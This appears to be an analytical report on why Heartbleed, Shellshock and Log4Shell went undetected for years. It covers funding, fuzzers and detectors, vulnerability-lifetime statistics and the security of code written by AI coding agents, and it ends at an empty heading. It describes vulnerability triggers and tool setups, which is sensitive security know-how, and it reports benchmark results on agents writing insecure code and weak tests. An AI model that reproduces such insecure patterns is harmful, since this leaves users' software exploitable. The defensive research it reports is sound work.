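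The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) later replaced the Initiative. In February 2022 it started Alpha-Omega, a programme to help maintainers find unknown vulnerabilities in 10,000 widely used projects. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that two technology companies initially gave the programme $5 million, or $500 per project if divided equally.

Log4j's largest known grant came from the German government. The Sovereign Tech Agency's *Log4j* puts it at €596,160 for 2023 and 2024. The money supported three maintainers, and the Sovereign Tech Fund, as the agency was then called, reported that two were leaving full-time jobs to do the work. Apache Logging Services' *Receiving Support from the Sovereign Tech Fund* (2023) lists improvements such as an automated release process, more modern code and published lists of the components in each release. The team also planned better tests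 and documentation, and thought many of the improvements would have been impossible without the grant. The agency has since hired outside developers too, and Neighbourhoodie's *NH:STA S01E05 Log4j* (2025) describes their work moving Log4j's test suites to a new system.

Much of this spending makes it easier to respond to a flaw after it is found. With a component list, a company can check whether it uses Log4j, and a faster release process delivers a repair sooner. These measures would have saved a lot of work in December 2021, but would not have revealed in 2014 that Log4j carried out lookups in messages. Much of the work funded by the Sovereign Tech Agency's *Eclipse Foundation* grant also helps after a flaw is found. The grant gives another group of Java projects €515,200 for 2024 and 2025, and pays for component lists and vulnerability monitoring.

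A bug bounty is closer to what was missing, because it pays outsiders to look for unknown flaws. Log4j now has one, also funded with German public money. In *Lessons from Log4Shell*, Karwasz counts 140 reports since July 2024 for Log4j and two related logging libraries. Ten led to new CVE numbers, but the small teams still had to deal with the other 130.

The teams have not grown in any lasting way. Two active maintainers do most of the work on Log4j, and Karwasz calls keeping the project going the "hardest and unsolved problem". He wants someone other than the author to review every change, but with so few maintainers, that reviewer will often be the only other person who knows the code well.

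Offering to pay more people has not solved this. Grobmeier told GitHub that many team members turned down money because they already had jobs or because it would have complicated their taxes. He found training and a community just as important as money. He also suggested that Log4Shell might not have happened if GitHub's security training, which GitHub was promoting, had existed five years earlier. The vulnerable code was already in use by then, so at best the training could have helped someone find the flaw.

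After Heartbleed, an article in ACM Queue proposed a simpler arrangement in which a developer would send regular invoices to companies that used the software. About a dozen companies could together pay one good programmer to work on it full time. The author had worked this way on two other open-source projects. Because the payments would not be for a particular feature, the developer could use the time to review old code, but would still have to choose to do so.

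None of these programmes shows by itself that funding shortens the time a flaw stays hidden. The Board was cautious about a related proposal for the US government to set up its own open-source security teams, noting "a lack of quantitative evidence" that such teams would have improved the discovery of Log4Shell. A useful test would compare the dates when flaws entered the code and when they were found, in similar projects with and without funding. Log4j's ten bounty discoveries could provide some of those dates, but Karwasz does not say how old the flaws were.

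## What finds such flaws once someone looks for them?

After each disclosure, people ran tools on the flawed code to see which ones could have found the problem earlier. Free tools took about six hours to find Heartbleed and less than five minutes to find Log4Shell. The testers had an advantage, though, because they already knew there was a flaw to find. The Log4Shell test also needed a new detector, built for that kind of attack.

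### Heartbleed under two memory checkers

The simplest test was to send a vulnerable copy of OpenSSL a heartbeat with a false length and see whether a memory checker reported an error. Christopher Celi of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology did this in July 2014 and gave Wheeler the results. He used OpenSSL 1.0.1e, from February 2013, and two checkers, AddressSanitizer and Valgrind. A developer has to recompile a program to use AddressSanitizer. Valgrind runs the already compiled program on a simulated processor, where it can inspect each use of memory.

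AddressSanitizer and Valgrind both detected the over-read. When OpenSSL received a false heartbeat, AddressSanitizer stopped it and reported an attempted read of 65,535 bytes, while a normal heartbeat caused no error. Valgrind reported an invalid read inside `memcpy` and named the heartbeat function that had called it. Its report also showed that the memory came from the standard `malloc`, which is further evidence against the claim that OpenSSL's own allocator would have hidden the over-read.

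AddressSanitizer and Valgrind differ mainly in speed. Wheeler puts the average slowdown at 73% for AddressSanitizer, while Valgrind often makes a program 25 to 50 times slower. This matters for fuzzing, which may run a program millions of times. Celi also preferred AddressSanitizer for fuzzing because it crashes the program as soon as it detects an error, although he found Valgrind's reports easier to read.

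Some systems could even have caught the over-read on a working server. OpenBSD, a Unix-like system known for its security, can place a guard page after a piece of memory, and any program that tries to read the guard page crashes. Small pieces of memory don't get a guard page immediately after them, but Wheeler calculates that an over-read from one would leak at most half a page, often about 2 kilobytes, instead of 64 kilobytes.

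Celi's tests show that a tester could have detected the over-read, but he sent a message he knew would cause it. He pointed out that someone testing OpenSSL before the disclosure would probably have needed a fuzzer to generate the right bytes.

### An afl run that took six hours

A fuzzer found Heartbleed a year after its disclosure. Böck (2015), in *How Heartbleed could've been found*, describes how he combined AddressSanitizer with the fuzzer afl (american fuzzy lop). As afl runs a program, it records which parts of the code each input reaches. If a changed input reaches new code, afl keeps it and changes it further, so afl can reach code deep in a program without a description of the input format.

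At the time, afl could supply a program only with files, not network traffic. So Böck wrote a small program that made two copies of OpenSSL set up an encrypted connection with each other and saved each message as a file. It could also replace one of the messages with a file he chose. He gave afl the client's first message, which is not a heartbeat, and let it generate variations. He tested OpenSSL 1.0.1f, the last version with the flaw.

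After about six hours, AddressSanitizer reported a crash. OpenSSL was waiting for the client's opening message when it received one of afl's variations and treated it as a heartbeat. It then tried to read 32,768 bytes and ran past the end of a 17,736-byte buffer.

Some of Böck's precautions were unnecessary. He first switched off OpenSSL's allocator, but found the flaw with it on as well. He also altered the random number generator to make every run behave the same way, but this made no noticeable difference to how long the search took. Kostya Serebryany repeated the experiment with a different fuzzer and found the flaw even faster.

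### New rules for scanners

Static analysis tools missed Heartbleed because they failed to trace the sender's data through OpenSSL. The one reported exception, CQual++, apparently found the bug without special configuration, but the claim is hard to check because it comes from an anonymous message that Daniel Wilkerson quoted in the tool's documentation.

Coverity's engineers got their scanner to find Heartbleed by having it use byte swapping as a new clue. Black Duck recounts that they noticed OpenSSL swapped the bytes of the heartbeat's length. Network protocols usually send the larger part of a number first, while most common processors store the smaller part first. A length of 5 arrives as the bytes 0 and 5, which such a processor would read as 1,280 if the program didn't swap them. Programs rarely swap bytes for other reasons, so the engineers guessed that a swapped number had probably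 come from outside the program.

Under the new rule, the scanner treats a number as untrusted if the program has swapped its bytes and joined them into a larger number. It warns if the number then reaches an operation where it could do harm, such as setting the length of a copy. The scanner can therefore start near the faulty line instead of following the data from the network.

The rule found Heartbleed and a handful of other possible errors in OpenSSL. The engineers believed, or at least hoped, that the others were false alarms. Wheeler called the rule clever but expected it to catch only Heartbleed and extremely similar flaws. It would not have helped with bash or Log4j because the untrusted input there was text, with no bytes to swap.

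### The advantage of knowing the answer

Coverity's engineers designed the rule after studying Heartbleed, so its success is weak evidence of what they could have found beforehand. Michal Zalewski, who wrote afl, was equally cautious about Böck's result. He argued that people looking for a bug they already know about can hardly avoid adjusting the test to find it, even unintentionally. He wanted to know whether anyone would have thought to use the tool this way on this code before the disclosure and, if so, why nobody had.

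The answer to the first part is probably yes. Böck tried not to use what he knew about heartbeats, and an ordinary handshake message is a natural place to start. OpenSSL was also an obvious program to test. But he knew the flaw was an over-read, and he chose a tool that detects over-reads.

There were also practical reasons nobody had done it. Böck could not get an earlier version of afl to work with AddressSanitizer, and few people knew about afl before Zalewski used it on bash in 2014. Wheeler added that testers needed time to learn that the two tools worked well together. Saving network messages as files also took extra work. In the same discussion, Seth Arnold of Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, thought the trick was clever but would not extend far beyond the opening messages of a few protocols.

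Zalewski later called the result "an interesting anecdote" and said he would judge his own tool at least as strictly as a competitor's. Wheeler thought it was good evidence that the method was worth trying, but agreed that the real test would be using it on more network protocols. Böck had already tried it on the latest OpenSSL code and found nothing. His experiment shows that free tools could find Heartbleed by 2015, but not how likely someone was to set them up correctly in 2013.

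### What afl found in bash

Zalewski's work on bash is better evidence for afl, because it uncovered flaws that nobody had reported. He gave the fuzzer a short, valid function definition to vary, and each variation went into an environment variable before bash started. In a couple of hours on a single processor core, afl found two new vulnerabilities and three of the four already reported. Zalewski (2014) described these results in *the other bash RCEs (CVE-2014-6277 and CVE-2014-6278)* on 1 October 2014, a week after Shellshock became public.

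One of the new flaws was a memory error. Bash used a stored address without setting it first, which could crash the program. Fuzzers are good at finding errors like this. Wheeler concludes that standard methods worked quickly once people knew the parser was open to attack.

It is less clear that afl would have found the original flaw. Zalewski's starting text already included the characters `() {`, which tell bash to import a function. Guessing those four characters at random would succeed about once in 4.3 billion attempts. A tester could have got a suitable starting text by exporting a function and copying the result, but only if they knew about the feature and thought it worth testing.

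Even with the right starting text, the fuzzer would have needed a way to detect the problem. Bash didn't crash when it ran an extra command after a function definition. Shells are meant to run commands, so a tool that only checked for failures would have missed it. Wheeler quotes the security researcher Crispin Cowan, who considered command injection (getting a program to run an attacker's commands) "*much* harder" to detect than memory corruption.

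A tester could have added an oracle, for example by writing a test that put random text into bash's variables, started bash with nothing to do, and failed if bash ran any command. But someone would first have had to decide that text in a variable should never make bash run a command. Two months after the disclosure, Chazelas argued that the real problem had no CVE number because it was not a bug but "a very unsafe design" that exposed the parser to untrusted data.

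### A new detector for Log4j

Memory checkers were even less use for Log4j, because Java normally prevents a program from reading past the end of a buffer, but fuzzers can find other faults in Java code. OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software, began accepting Java projects in March 2021, nine months before Log4Shell became public, using Jazzer, a fuzzer from the security company Code Intelligence. According to Google's *Fuzzing Java in OSS-Fuzz* (2021), testers could wait for a crash or write their own checks for correct behaviour.

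*Fuzzing Java with Jazzer* (Meumertzheim, 2022) gives an example of such a check. The JsonSanitizer library is supposed to make data safe to include in a web page. The tester added a rule that its output must never contain the tag that ends a script, since any text after that tag could change the page. Jazzer found an input that broke the rule, and the flaw received a CVE number. JsonSanitizer didn't crash on that input, so without the rule Jazzer would have counted the result as normal.

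A fuzzer needed a rule about JNDI to find the Log4j flaw. On 16 December 2021, a week after the disclosure, Google (2021) announced that Code Intelligence had extended Jazzer to detect remote JNDI lookups and had started continuous fuzzing of Log4j. Google paid Code Intelligence $25,000 for the work. The new detector checks calls to JNDI and reports an error if text from the fuzzer can make the program look up an object on another machine.

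A very short test program passed the fuzzer's text to Log4j as an error message. In Meumertzheim's demonstration, the detector reported a remote lookup after 284 seconds. Meumertzheim's *Finding the log4j RCE With Fuzzing* adds that Code Intelligence released the detector as open-source software, so testers could use it on other Java programs too.

Meumertzheim qualified what the demonstration proved, warning his audience that "Hindsight is 20/20". Besides the detector, Jazzer had needed a better way to track searches in Java's lookup tables. Log4j uses such a table to match a prefix like `jndi` to the right kind of lookup, so the change helped the fuzzer find which prefixes would work. The test also succeeded only when the fuzzer targeted Log4j directly. A company that fuzzed its own web shop would probably have missed the flaw, even if the shop used Log4j.

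A later competition tested whether automated systems could find Log4Shell with the detector available. The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), run by the US defence research agency DARPA from 2023 to 2025, asked teams to build systems that used language models to find and repair flaws in C and Java programs without human help (*SoK*, 2026). For one task in the final, which had seven teams according to AIxCC's *Open Source Archive*, the organisers recreated the change that had introduced Log4Shell. AIxCC's *Brick Pony*, the record of that task, shows that three teams proved the flaw existed and two repaired it.

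The organisers had expected the flaw to be easy to recognise because it was famous and Jazzer had a detector for it. Four teams still failed to score for finding it. Their systems may have recognised Log4Shell but failed to produce a working proof. Even so, the result suggests that a suitable detector does not guarantee success.

### Why the tools needed different rules

AddressSanitizer works on so many programs because no program should read past the end of a buffer, whether it is a photo viewer or an encryption library. Heartbleed made OpenSSL do this, so a tool could report the flaw without any rules specific to heartbeats.

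No equally general rule forbids a program to run a command or fetch an object from another machine. Bash and Log4j were supposed to do these things, and they were dangerous because a stranger could supply the text they acted on. A useful rule therefore has to specify which actions a program may take and who may control them. The extra commands in Shellshock were an unintended effect of the code, but a tool could not have identified them as a flaw just because bash ran them.

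Testers can sometimes find errors without specifying the right answer in advance. Böck's Fuzzing Project describes an arithmetic error in OpenSSL that he found by comparing its results with those of another library, libgcrypt. If two libraries give different answers to the same calculation, at least one must be wrong. A tester could also compare two methods within one library, such as squaring a number and multiplying it by itself.

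The same method would have been less useful for bash and Log4j. A comparison with ksh would have shown that bash imported functions and ksh did not, but Ramey considered this an advantage of bash. Unlike other logging libraries, Log4j replaced lookups in messages, and its own test required it to. In both cases, someone would still have had to recognise the difference as a danger.

People also disagree about which behaviour counts as a flaw. OpenSSF reports that some discoveries from the AI Cyber Challenge were not security problems under the affected project's own rules. Apache POI is a library for reading office documents, and its developers tell users to expect any type of exception (an error signal) when it processes a document. A fuzzer that reports every exception would produce many warnings that the developers do not regard as vulnerabilities.

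Once someone has defined a dangerous action, other projects can reuse the rule. By April 2022, Jazzer had detectors for several other kinds of attack, including input that ends up in operating system commands. Its rule for JNDI was similar to advice from Black Hat in 2016, so the idea behind the detector was more than five years old when Code Intelligence built it.

### Language models and old flaws

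A language model may have read about a famous flaw during training, so rediscovering one is a weak test. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues therefore used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to look for unknown flaws. In April 2026, they reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let attackers crash machines remotely, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a heavily fuzzed video library.

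OpenBSD's developers had already fixed the flaw in their code, and FFmpeg's had fixed three of the flaws the model found. Security contractors hired by Anthropic manually reviewed 198 reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. But more than 99% of the vulnerabilities found were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details and outsiders could not check most of its claims.

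The company AISLE says its AI system found all twelve vulnerabilities that OpenSSL disclosed in January 2026. According to the company's account in Schneier (2026), *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, three of them dated from 1998 to 2000, and OpenSSL accepted AISLE's repairs for five. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* independently confirms that AISLE researchers found flaws in the library, though it credits one discovery jointly to them and a researcher from another company.

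None of the flaws described in these reports closely resembles Log4Shell, which was a harmful feature working as designed. The reported flaws are coding errors. Those in OpenBSD and FFmpeg are memory errors, and Tom's Hardware's *AI-assisted cybersecurity team discovers 12 OpenSSL vulnerabilities* lists crashes, memory problems and an encryption fault.

This is only weak evidence that language models would miss a flaw like Log4Shell. Carlini and colleagues focused on memory errors, partly because AddressSanitizer could confirm them. Confirming that a working feature is dangerous also requires knowing what the program should allow a stranger to do.

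## Which shared conditions explain the delay?

People have blamed the three flaws on rarely used code, obscure features, overworked maintainers, misplaced trust in input, a lack of negative tests and the belief that someone else had checked the code. Only the misplaced trust and the lack of negative tests were fully present in all three cases. These two conditions explain how the flaws got past each project's own checks, but not why one lasted two years and another 25. Data on thousands of other vulnerabilities suggest that luck and the age of the code explain part of that difference.

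| Condition | Heartbleed | Shellshock | Log4Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely exercised parsing | Partly present: heartbeats were on by default, but few programs sent them | Absent: bash examined all its environment variables at every start | Absent: Log4j routinely searched messages for lookups |
| A feature few people knew | Partly present: a public standard described it, but hardly anyone used it | Present: even experienced users had not heard of function export | Present: the manual did not describe lookups in messages until 2021 |
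| Too few maintainers | Partly present: only one developer worked full time, but he reviewed the change | Present: one volunteer maintained bash for most of the period | Partly present: a volunteer team reviewed the patch but had no resources for a security review |
| Misplaced trust in input | Present: OpenSSL used the sender's stated length unchecked | Present: the trust was reasonable in 1989, but not once web servers passed on strangers' text | Present: Log4j carried out lookups in text that strangers could write |
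| Missing negative tests | Present: no test sent a false length | Present: there is no record of a test with text after the closing brace | Present: the existing test required the lookup to work |
| Belief that others had checked | Partly present: many companies relied on OpenSSL without an audit, but researchers did examine it | Partly present: people trusted bash, mostly because they saw nothing in it to check | Absent: developers thought logging harmless, so the question hardly arose |

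The rows on trust and negative tests describe largely the same condition, because a developer who doesn't expect hostile input has no reason to test for it.

The evidence for the last row is the weakest, because it concerns what people believed, which few of them wrote down. One clue is a remark by Brian Fox, bash's first author, which Wheeler quotes from a *Wired* article. Fox said that bash had been in use for 27 years before anyone found such a bug, and called this "a pretty impressive ratio of usage to bugs found". All that use was good evidence that bash worked for its users, but little evidence that anyone had looked for a way to attack it.

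### Rare inputs in code that ran constantly

Rarely exercised parsing explains the delay fairly well for Heartbleed, because people tend to notice errors in code that runs often. It doesn't explain the delay for Shellshock or Log4Shell, where the parsing code did run often. If a server started bash 1,000 times a day with 30 environment variables each time, bash checked for function definitions 30,000 times a day. Log4j searched for lookups while writing log messages, so on a busy website that code ran almost constantly.

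The input that triggered each flaw was rare. Heartbleed required a message with a false length, Shellshock a variable with a command after the closing brace of a function definition, and Log4Shell a logged message containing a JNDI lookup that named another machine. Ordinary programs had no reason to produce such input, but an attacker who knew about the flaw could do so at will. The code's long record of running without trouble was therefore poor evidence of how it would behave under attack.

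Log4j's processing of lookups in messages caused both a nuisance and a vulnerability. Apache Camel's date placeholders triggered the nuisance in normal use, and a user complained four months after the general release. The vulnerability required a JNDI lookup, which normal messages didn't contain, and nobody reported it to the project for another seven years. The maintainers and the design were the same in both cases, so the nuisance was probably reported sooner because date placeholders appeared in messages more often than JNDI lookups did.

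The distinction also affects where a reviewer should look, because someone searching for little-used code would have found OpenSSL's heartbeat functions but missed the vulnerable parts of bash and Log4j.

### Why three famous cases are not enough

When Shellshock became public, Schneier (2014), in *Nasty Vulnerability found in Bash*, predicted that people would pair it with Heartbleed and claim a trend in open-source software. He asked for "actual data other than these two instances". Log4Shell is a third instance, but it adds little evidence of a trend. People study these flaws because they are famous, and they are famous partly because they stayed hidden in so much software. Few people would have heard of a similar mistake if a colleague had noticed it within a week.

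The table also lacks a comparison with ordinary code. If nine out of ten parsers had no negative tests, three flawed parsers picked at random would all lack them about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), even if such tests had no effect on how long flaws survive.

Some of the conditions are common among known vulnerabilities. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* covers 3,663 of them. Developers mostly removed these by adding input checks, so a missing check can't by itself distinguish the flaws that lasted longest. Developers with heavy workloads made most of the changes that contributed to the flaws, often during maintenance. Half of the vulnerabilities remained unfixed for more than a year.

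### How long vulnerabilities usually last

The most useful baseline is *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022), which measured the lifetimes of 5,436 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++, including Linux, Firefox and OpenSSL. A lifetime runs from the change that introduced a flaw to the change that repaired it, so it differs slightly from the time the flaw stayed hidden.

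It is harder to date a vulnerability's introduction than its repair. For 1,171 vulnerabilities, developers or earlier researchers had already traced the introduction by hand. For the rest, the team estimated the date from each project's version history, which records when someone last changed each line. They took a weighted average of the dates of the lines that a repair removed and of certain lines next to those it added. If three of those lines dated from 2010 and one from 2014, the estimate would be 2011.

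When the team tried this on the hand-traced vulnerabilities, the estimated lifetimes were on average only 117 days too long. Individual estimates were much less accurate, with a standard deviation of more than 900 days. The method therefore suits averages over many flaws but not dating a single one, and the team required at least 20 flaws for any average.

The mean lifetime was 1,501 days, about four years, and the median was 1,078 days, just under three years. Project means ranged from 758 days in the Chromium browser to 3,169 in tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. OpenSSL's mean was 2,602 days, more than seven years.

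The dates of the three flaws are known, so they can be placed on this scale without the estimate. Heartbleed was in the code for 828 days, which is below the median. The median for OpenSSL was 2,509 days, about three times as long, so Heartbleed was found early for an OpenSSL flaw. The two-year delay needs no special explanation, but the report still has to explain how the flaw was released.

Log4Shell lasted 3,062 days from the change that added JNDI lookups to the repair. That is longer than 80% of the vulnerabilities studied by Alexopoulos and colleagues, but short of the slowest tenth, which starts at 3,520 days. They count from the first change that contributed to a flaw. For Log4Shell, this was arguably the October 2011 change that allowed lookups in messages, which would give 3,700 days and put it in the slowest tenth. Either way, the comparison is loose, because Log4j is written in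 Java and was not one of the 11 projects in the study.

Shellshock lasted about 9,180 days, far outside the usual range. Four of the five longest-lived vulnerabilities traced by hand were in Linux, and each lasted around 5,000 days.

### How much could be luck

The lifetimes closely follow an exponential distribution. This is the pattern one would get if every remaining flaw had the same chance of discovery each day, however long it had been there. The share of flaws still in the code after *t* days is then

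e^(−t/1,501).

About 78% of flaws remain after one year, and about 13% remain after 3,062 days, the age of Log4Shell. That 13% would last at least that long by chance, without being harder to find than the others. The good fit does not prove that all flaws are equally hard to find, but it makes Log4Shell's eight years weak evidence of unusual obstacles.

For Shellshock the formula gives about one in 450, but the researchers consider it a good fit only up to about 5,000 days. Beyond that, the age of the software limits how long a flaw can last, since a flaw can't be older than the program that contains it. They also found that vulnerability lifetimes rise and fall with the average age of a project's code. A flaw can last 25 years only in a program at least that old whose developers have left the relevant code in place. Bash met this condition, which is not in the table, but most software from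 1989 did not survive long enough to do so.

Other estimates are also around four years, although they measure different things. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) gives 218 weeks as the typical time before disclosure, but warns that this is probably too long because its method counts every version that might have been affected. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) reports a median of 1,527 days between the release that introduced a flaw and the release that fixed it, for OpenSSL and two similar libraries. That median is a lower bound because it leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet. Heartbleed took about half as long as the median.

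*Open Source, Open Threats?* (Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz, 2025), a later study, covers 31,267 vulnerability reports from 2017 to January 2025, in Java and nine other languages. The average lifespan of a vulnerability rose by 85% over the period, or by 95% according to the paper's introduction. The researchers see this as a sign of declining security, but a rising average can also mean that people are finding more of the old flaws. Alexopoulos and colleagues found a slower rise, of about 43 days a year, and linked it to ageing code. They thought it more likely that new flaws were arriving at least as fast as developers fixed them than that developers were catching up with a backlog of old ones.

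All these figures depend on uncertain starting dates. Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026) warn in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* that even Linux's careful records often give only an approximate date for when a vulnerability was introduced, because developers combine and reorganise changes. Among the 6,464 Linux vulnerabilities in their data, severity scores had almost no association with the time from introduction to repair. If that holds for other software, the top severity scores of Shellshock and Log4Shell were no reason to expect early discovery.

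### What larger studies suggest about the conditions

None of these studies measured whether a project had negative tests or whether people knew about a feature. The closest evidence comes from comparing different kinds of flaws and different parts of a program.

Alexopoulos and colleagues sorted vulnerabilities into six groups, such as memory errors and missing input checks. Lifetimes differed between groups in the combined data, but not by a statistically significant amount within Linux, Firefox or Chromium. The overall differences arose because projects with older code also had a different mix of flaws. The team concluded that people seem to find a project's vulnerabilities in random order.

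That counts against the idea that missing input checks are especially slow to find. It is less informative about the other conditions, because the groups are broad. A missing check belongs to the same group whether everyone uses the feature or nobody remembers it.

Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, found that bugs lasted longer in some parts of Linux than in others. Qu, who works for an investment fund, collected 125,183 bugs of all kinds from Linux's history, using notes in which developers name the change that caused the bug they are fixing. Bugs lasted an average of 4.2 years in the code for CAN, a network used in vehicles, and 4.0 years in the code for SCTP, a little-used internet protocol. The average was 1.4 years in graphics code and 1.1 years in BPF, which runs small programs inside Linux.

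Qu's explanation is that few people test the niche protocols, while graphics and BPF probably benefit from dedicated fuzzing. This is the best support in these studies for the second row of the table, though the age of the code could produce the same pattern. Much of BPF is newer than the networking code, so its bugs have had less time to go unnoticed.

Together, the two datasets also fit the argument about rare inputs. Half of the Linux bugs in Qu's data lasted less than 0.7 years, while the median Linux vulnerability in the earlier study lasted about 3.7 years. People report many ordinary bugs because the bugs affect them, but a vulnerability may affect nobody until an attacker uses it. The two studies cover different periods and used different methods, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

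Some of Qu's other results suggest progress but are hard to interpret. Linux bugs introduced in 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average, compared with 0.8 for those introduced in 2022, but as Qu points out, a bug from 2022 could not have lasted ten years by 2026. Qu therefore prefers to compare the share found within a year, which rose from 0% to 69%. The 69% is too high because it leaves out bugs from 2022 that are still undiscovered. The 0% is also suspicious, and probably means that few developers were writing such notes in 2010.

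### Two comparison cases

Missing negative tests let Apple's "goto fail" flaw go undetected, as they did Heartbleed, Shellshock and Log4Shell. The flaw first appeared in iOS 6 in September 2012, and Apple fixed it about 17 months later, in February 2014.

A negative test of the right kind could have stopped each of these flaws before release. But the same gap in testing was followed by delays of 17 months, two years, eight years and 25 years, so the missing tests did not determine how long a flaw lasted once the software was released.

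"Goto fail" was also easier to see than Heartbleed, because it came from an extra line of code rather than a missing one. That may have helped someone find it sooner, but the difference was less than a year and could also be chance.

The second case comes from netfilter, the part of Linux that filters network traffic. Netfilter keeps a list of open connections, and each entry includes a count of how many parts of the system are using it. Linux deletes an entry only when its count falls to zero. If the code had to pause while listing the connections, it added one to the count of the entry it had reached, so that the entry would still be there when it resumed. If it paused at the same entry twice in a row, it added two but later subtracted only one. The entry then stayed in memory permanently and could prevent Linux from shutting down a container (an isolated group of programs).

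According to Qu, a developer introduced this error in August 2006 while fixing a different one, and it remained until August 2025. Like Heartbleed, it resulted from a missing comparison. The developer who fixed it could reproduce it by running a stress test in a loop for about 20 minutes. Connections were listed routinely, but the listing rarely stopped twice at the same entry.

Linux has far more developers than bash or Log4j, and Przymus and colleagues describe a system in which maintainers review every patch to their part of the code. Netfilter is also well known. A long delay therefore does not require too few maintainers or an obscure feature. The comparison is limited because this fault affected reliability, and Qu does not report that attackers could exploit it. A security researcher would have had less reason to look for it than for Shellshock.

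### Were there enough eyeballs?

In his essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. In his longer version, if a project has enough testers and fellow developers, somebody will soon pin down almost any problem and somebody will see how to fix it.

Relying on user complaints works well for problems that people run into, such as Log4j's altered log entries. Heartbleed and Shellshock caused no such trouble in ordinary use, so people had to find them by reading or testing the code without any complaints to work from.

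Such readers may be scarce once code is a few years old. *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks* (2018) tracks changes to more than a billion lines of open-source code. Much of the editing happened in the first few versions after a release, and large parts of the code were often left unedited after that. A developer who has no reason to change a function usually has little reason to reread it, though edits are only a rough measure of attention because people can read code without changing it. Qu similarly argues that Linux's core networking code attracts few reviewers because it works.

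Reputation also affects which code people read. Zalewski, whom Wheeler quotes, suspected that the kind of neglect bash suffered was an even bigger problem for libraries that have no security function but handle files from strangers. He asked how much money went to libpng, FFmpeg and ImageMagick, which process images and video.

Raymond's claim also depends on readers asking the right question. Chazelas was asking what a stranger could do with a feature, whereas Seggelmann and Henson (the heartbeat code) and Schaefer (bash's functions) were trying to make one work or understand it.

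When Raymond discussed Heartbleed with Wheeler, he favored testing and argued that conventional methods, pushed hard enough, "can get you pretty close to never-break". Wheeler agreed that a good set of automated tests is powerful, particularly against ordinary defects, but thought that in most cases the only tests with any value for security were negative tests, which require someone to think of input that should fail.

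Old flaws can remain even when readers and tools look for attacks. Researchers who fuzzed Linux's USB code reported a batch of vulnerabilities in 2017 and another in 2019, when they resumed the work. Two of the longest-lived vulnerabilities that Alexopoulos and colleagues examined came from this code, and a fuzzer found both. The team saw no drop in the lifetimes of Linux's memory errors after modern fuzzers came into use around 2016. They caution that their data may not show the benefit of fuzzing, because developers fix many of the bugs that fuzzers find without giving them CVE numbers.

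There is also evidence that sustained attention makes code more secure. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, examined 22 years of vulnerabilities in OpenBSD and nine years of those in Firefox, and concluded that both became less vulnerable with age. It did not find that today's developers necessarily write safer code, which suggests that much of the improvement came from finding and repairing old mistakes. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that vulnerable code disappears sooner than code in general, as one would expect if people were finding flaws and not just replacing old lines. But the work is slow, and OpenBSD still contained the 27-year-old flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in 2026.

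## Does AI-written code repeat the conditions that hid the three flaws?

Language models often write code that uses untrusted input without checking it, and the tests they write often accept whatever the code does. These are close to the two conditions that all three flaws shared. Newer models make fewer of these mistakes, and by some measures their code is as safe as human-written code. It is too early to know how long the models' mistakes will go unnoticed.

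Much of the evidence concerns coding agents, which are programs that let a language model read a project's files, edit them, and run commands and tests. Some users check the code closely. Others practise "vibe coding", describing the software they want and accepting the code with little or no reading.

### Missing checks on untrusted input

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on features that human programmers had once written with security flaws. Their benchmark, SusVibes, is a fixed set of 186 tasks from open-source Python projects. For each task, they took a vulnerability that developers had repaired, went back to the version before the repair and removed the flawed feature. An agent then had to write the feature again from a description of what it should do. The description did not mention the security risk, because vibe coders usually don't know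 about it.

The researchers ran functional tests to check that the agent's feature worked, and security tests to check that its code didn't contain the old vulnerability. Each task averaged about 67 functional tests and 3.5 security tests. To qualify for the benchmark, the original human-written code had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests. So every project in the benchmark, like OpenSSL, had tests that its flawed code passed.

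SWE-agent, running the model Claude Sonnet 4, produced the most working code, passing the functional tests on 57% of tasks. It passed both the functional and security tests on only 11.8% of tasks, so about four in five of its working solutions were insecure. None of the 12 combinations of agent and model passed both on more than 12.9% of tasks.

SusVibes measures how often agents make a mistake where people are known to have made one. It includes only features that people had first written insecurely, so the human programmers would score zero. These figures therefore do not show that agents are worse than people.

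One of the agents' mistakes was in Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Checking a password takes a noticeable time, and Django deliberately spends about as long when an account has no usable password. The agent's version answered immediately in that case, so someone who timed the answers could have worked out which usernames existed. The answers were all correct, so a test that checked only the answers would have passed.

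Security warnings helped only a little in SusVibes. The agents already had a general reminder to consider security. Also telling Claude Sonnet 4 which type of weakness to avoid raised the share of solutions that both worked and were secure from 11.8% to 15.1%. Having the model first pick the likely weaknesses from a list raised that share to 14.5%, but the share that worked, secure or not, fell from 57% to 50%. The model picked about seven types per task and still often missed the relevant one. A prompt to check the lengths would probably have been enough for a human reviewer to catch Heartbleed, but the agent failed most tasks even with a similar prompt.

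All the SusVibes tasks are in Python, so they are a poor guide to memory errors like Heartbleed. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 105 tasks in C and C++, built from 41 projects that OSS-Fuzz tests. Each task recreates the point at which a developer introduced a memory error. Agents struggled to write code that was both correct and secure on these tasks too. An earlier benchmark, BaxBench, asks agents to write server programs and tests both function and security, but Zhao and colleagues count only 13 types of weakness in it, compared with 79 in SusVibes.

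### Newer models on the same tasks

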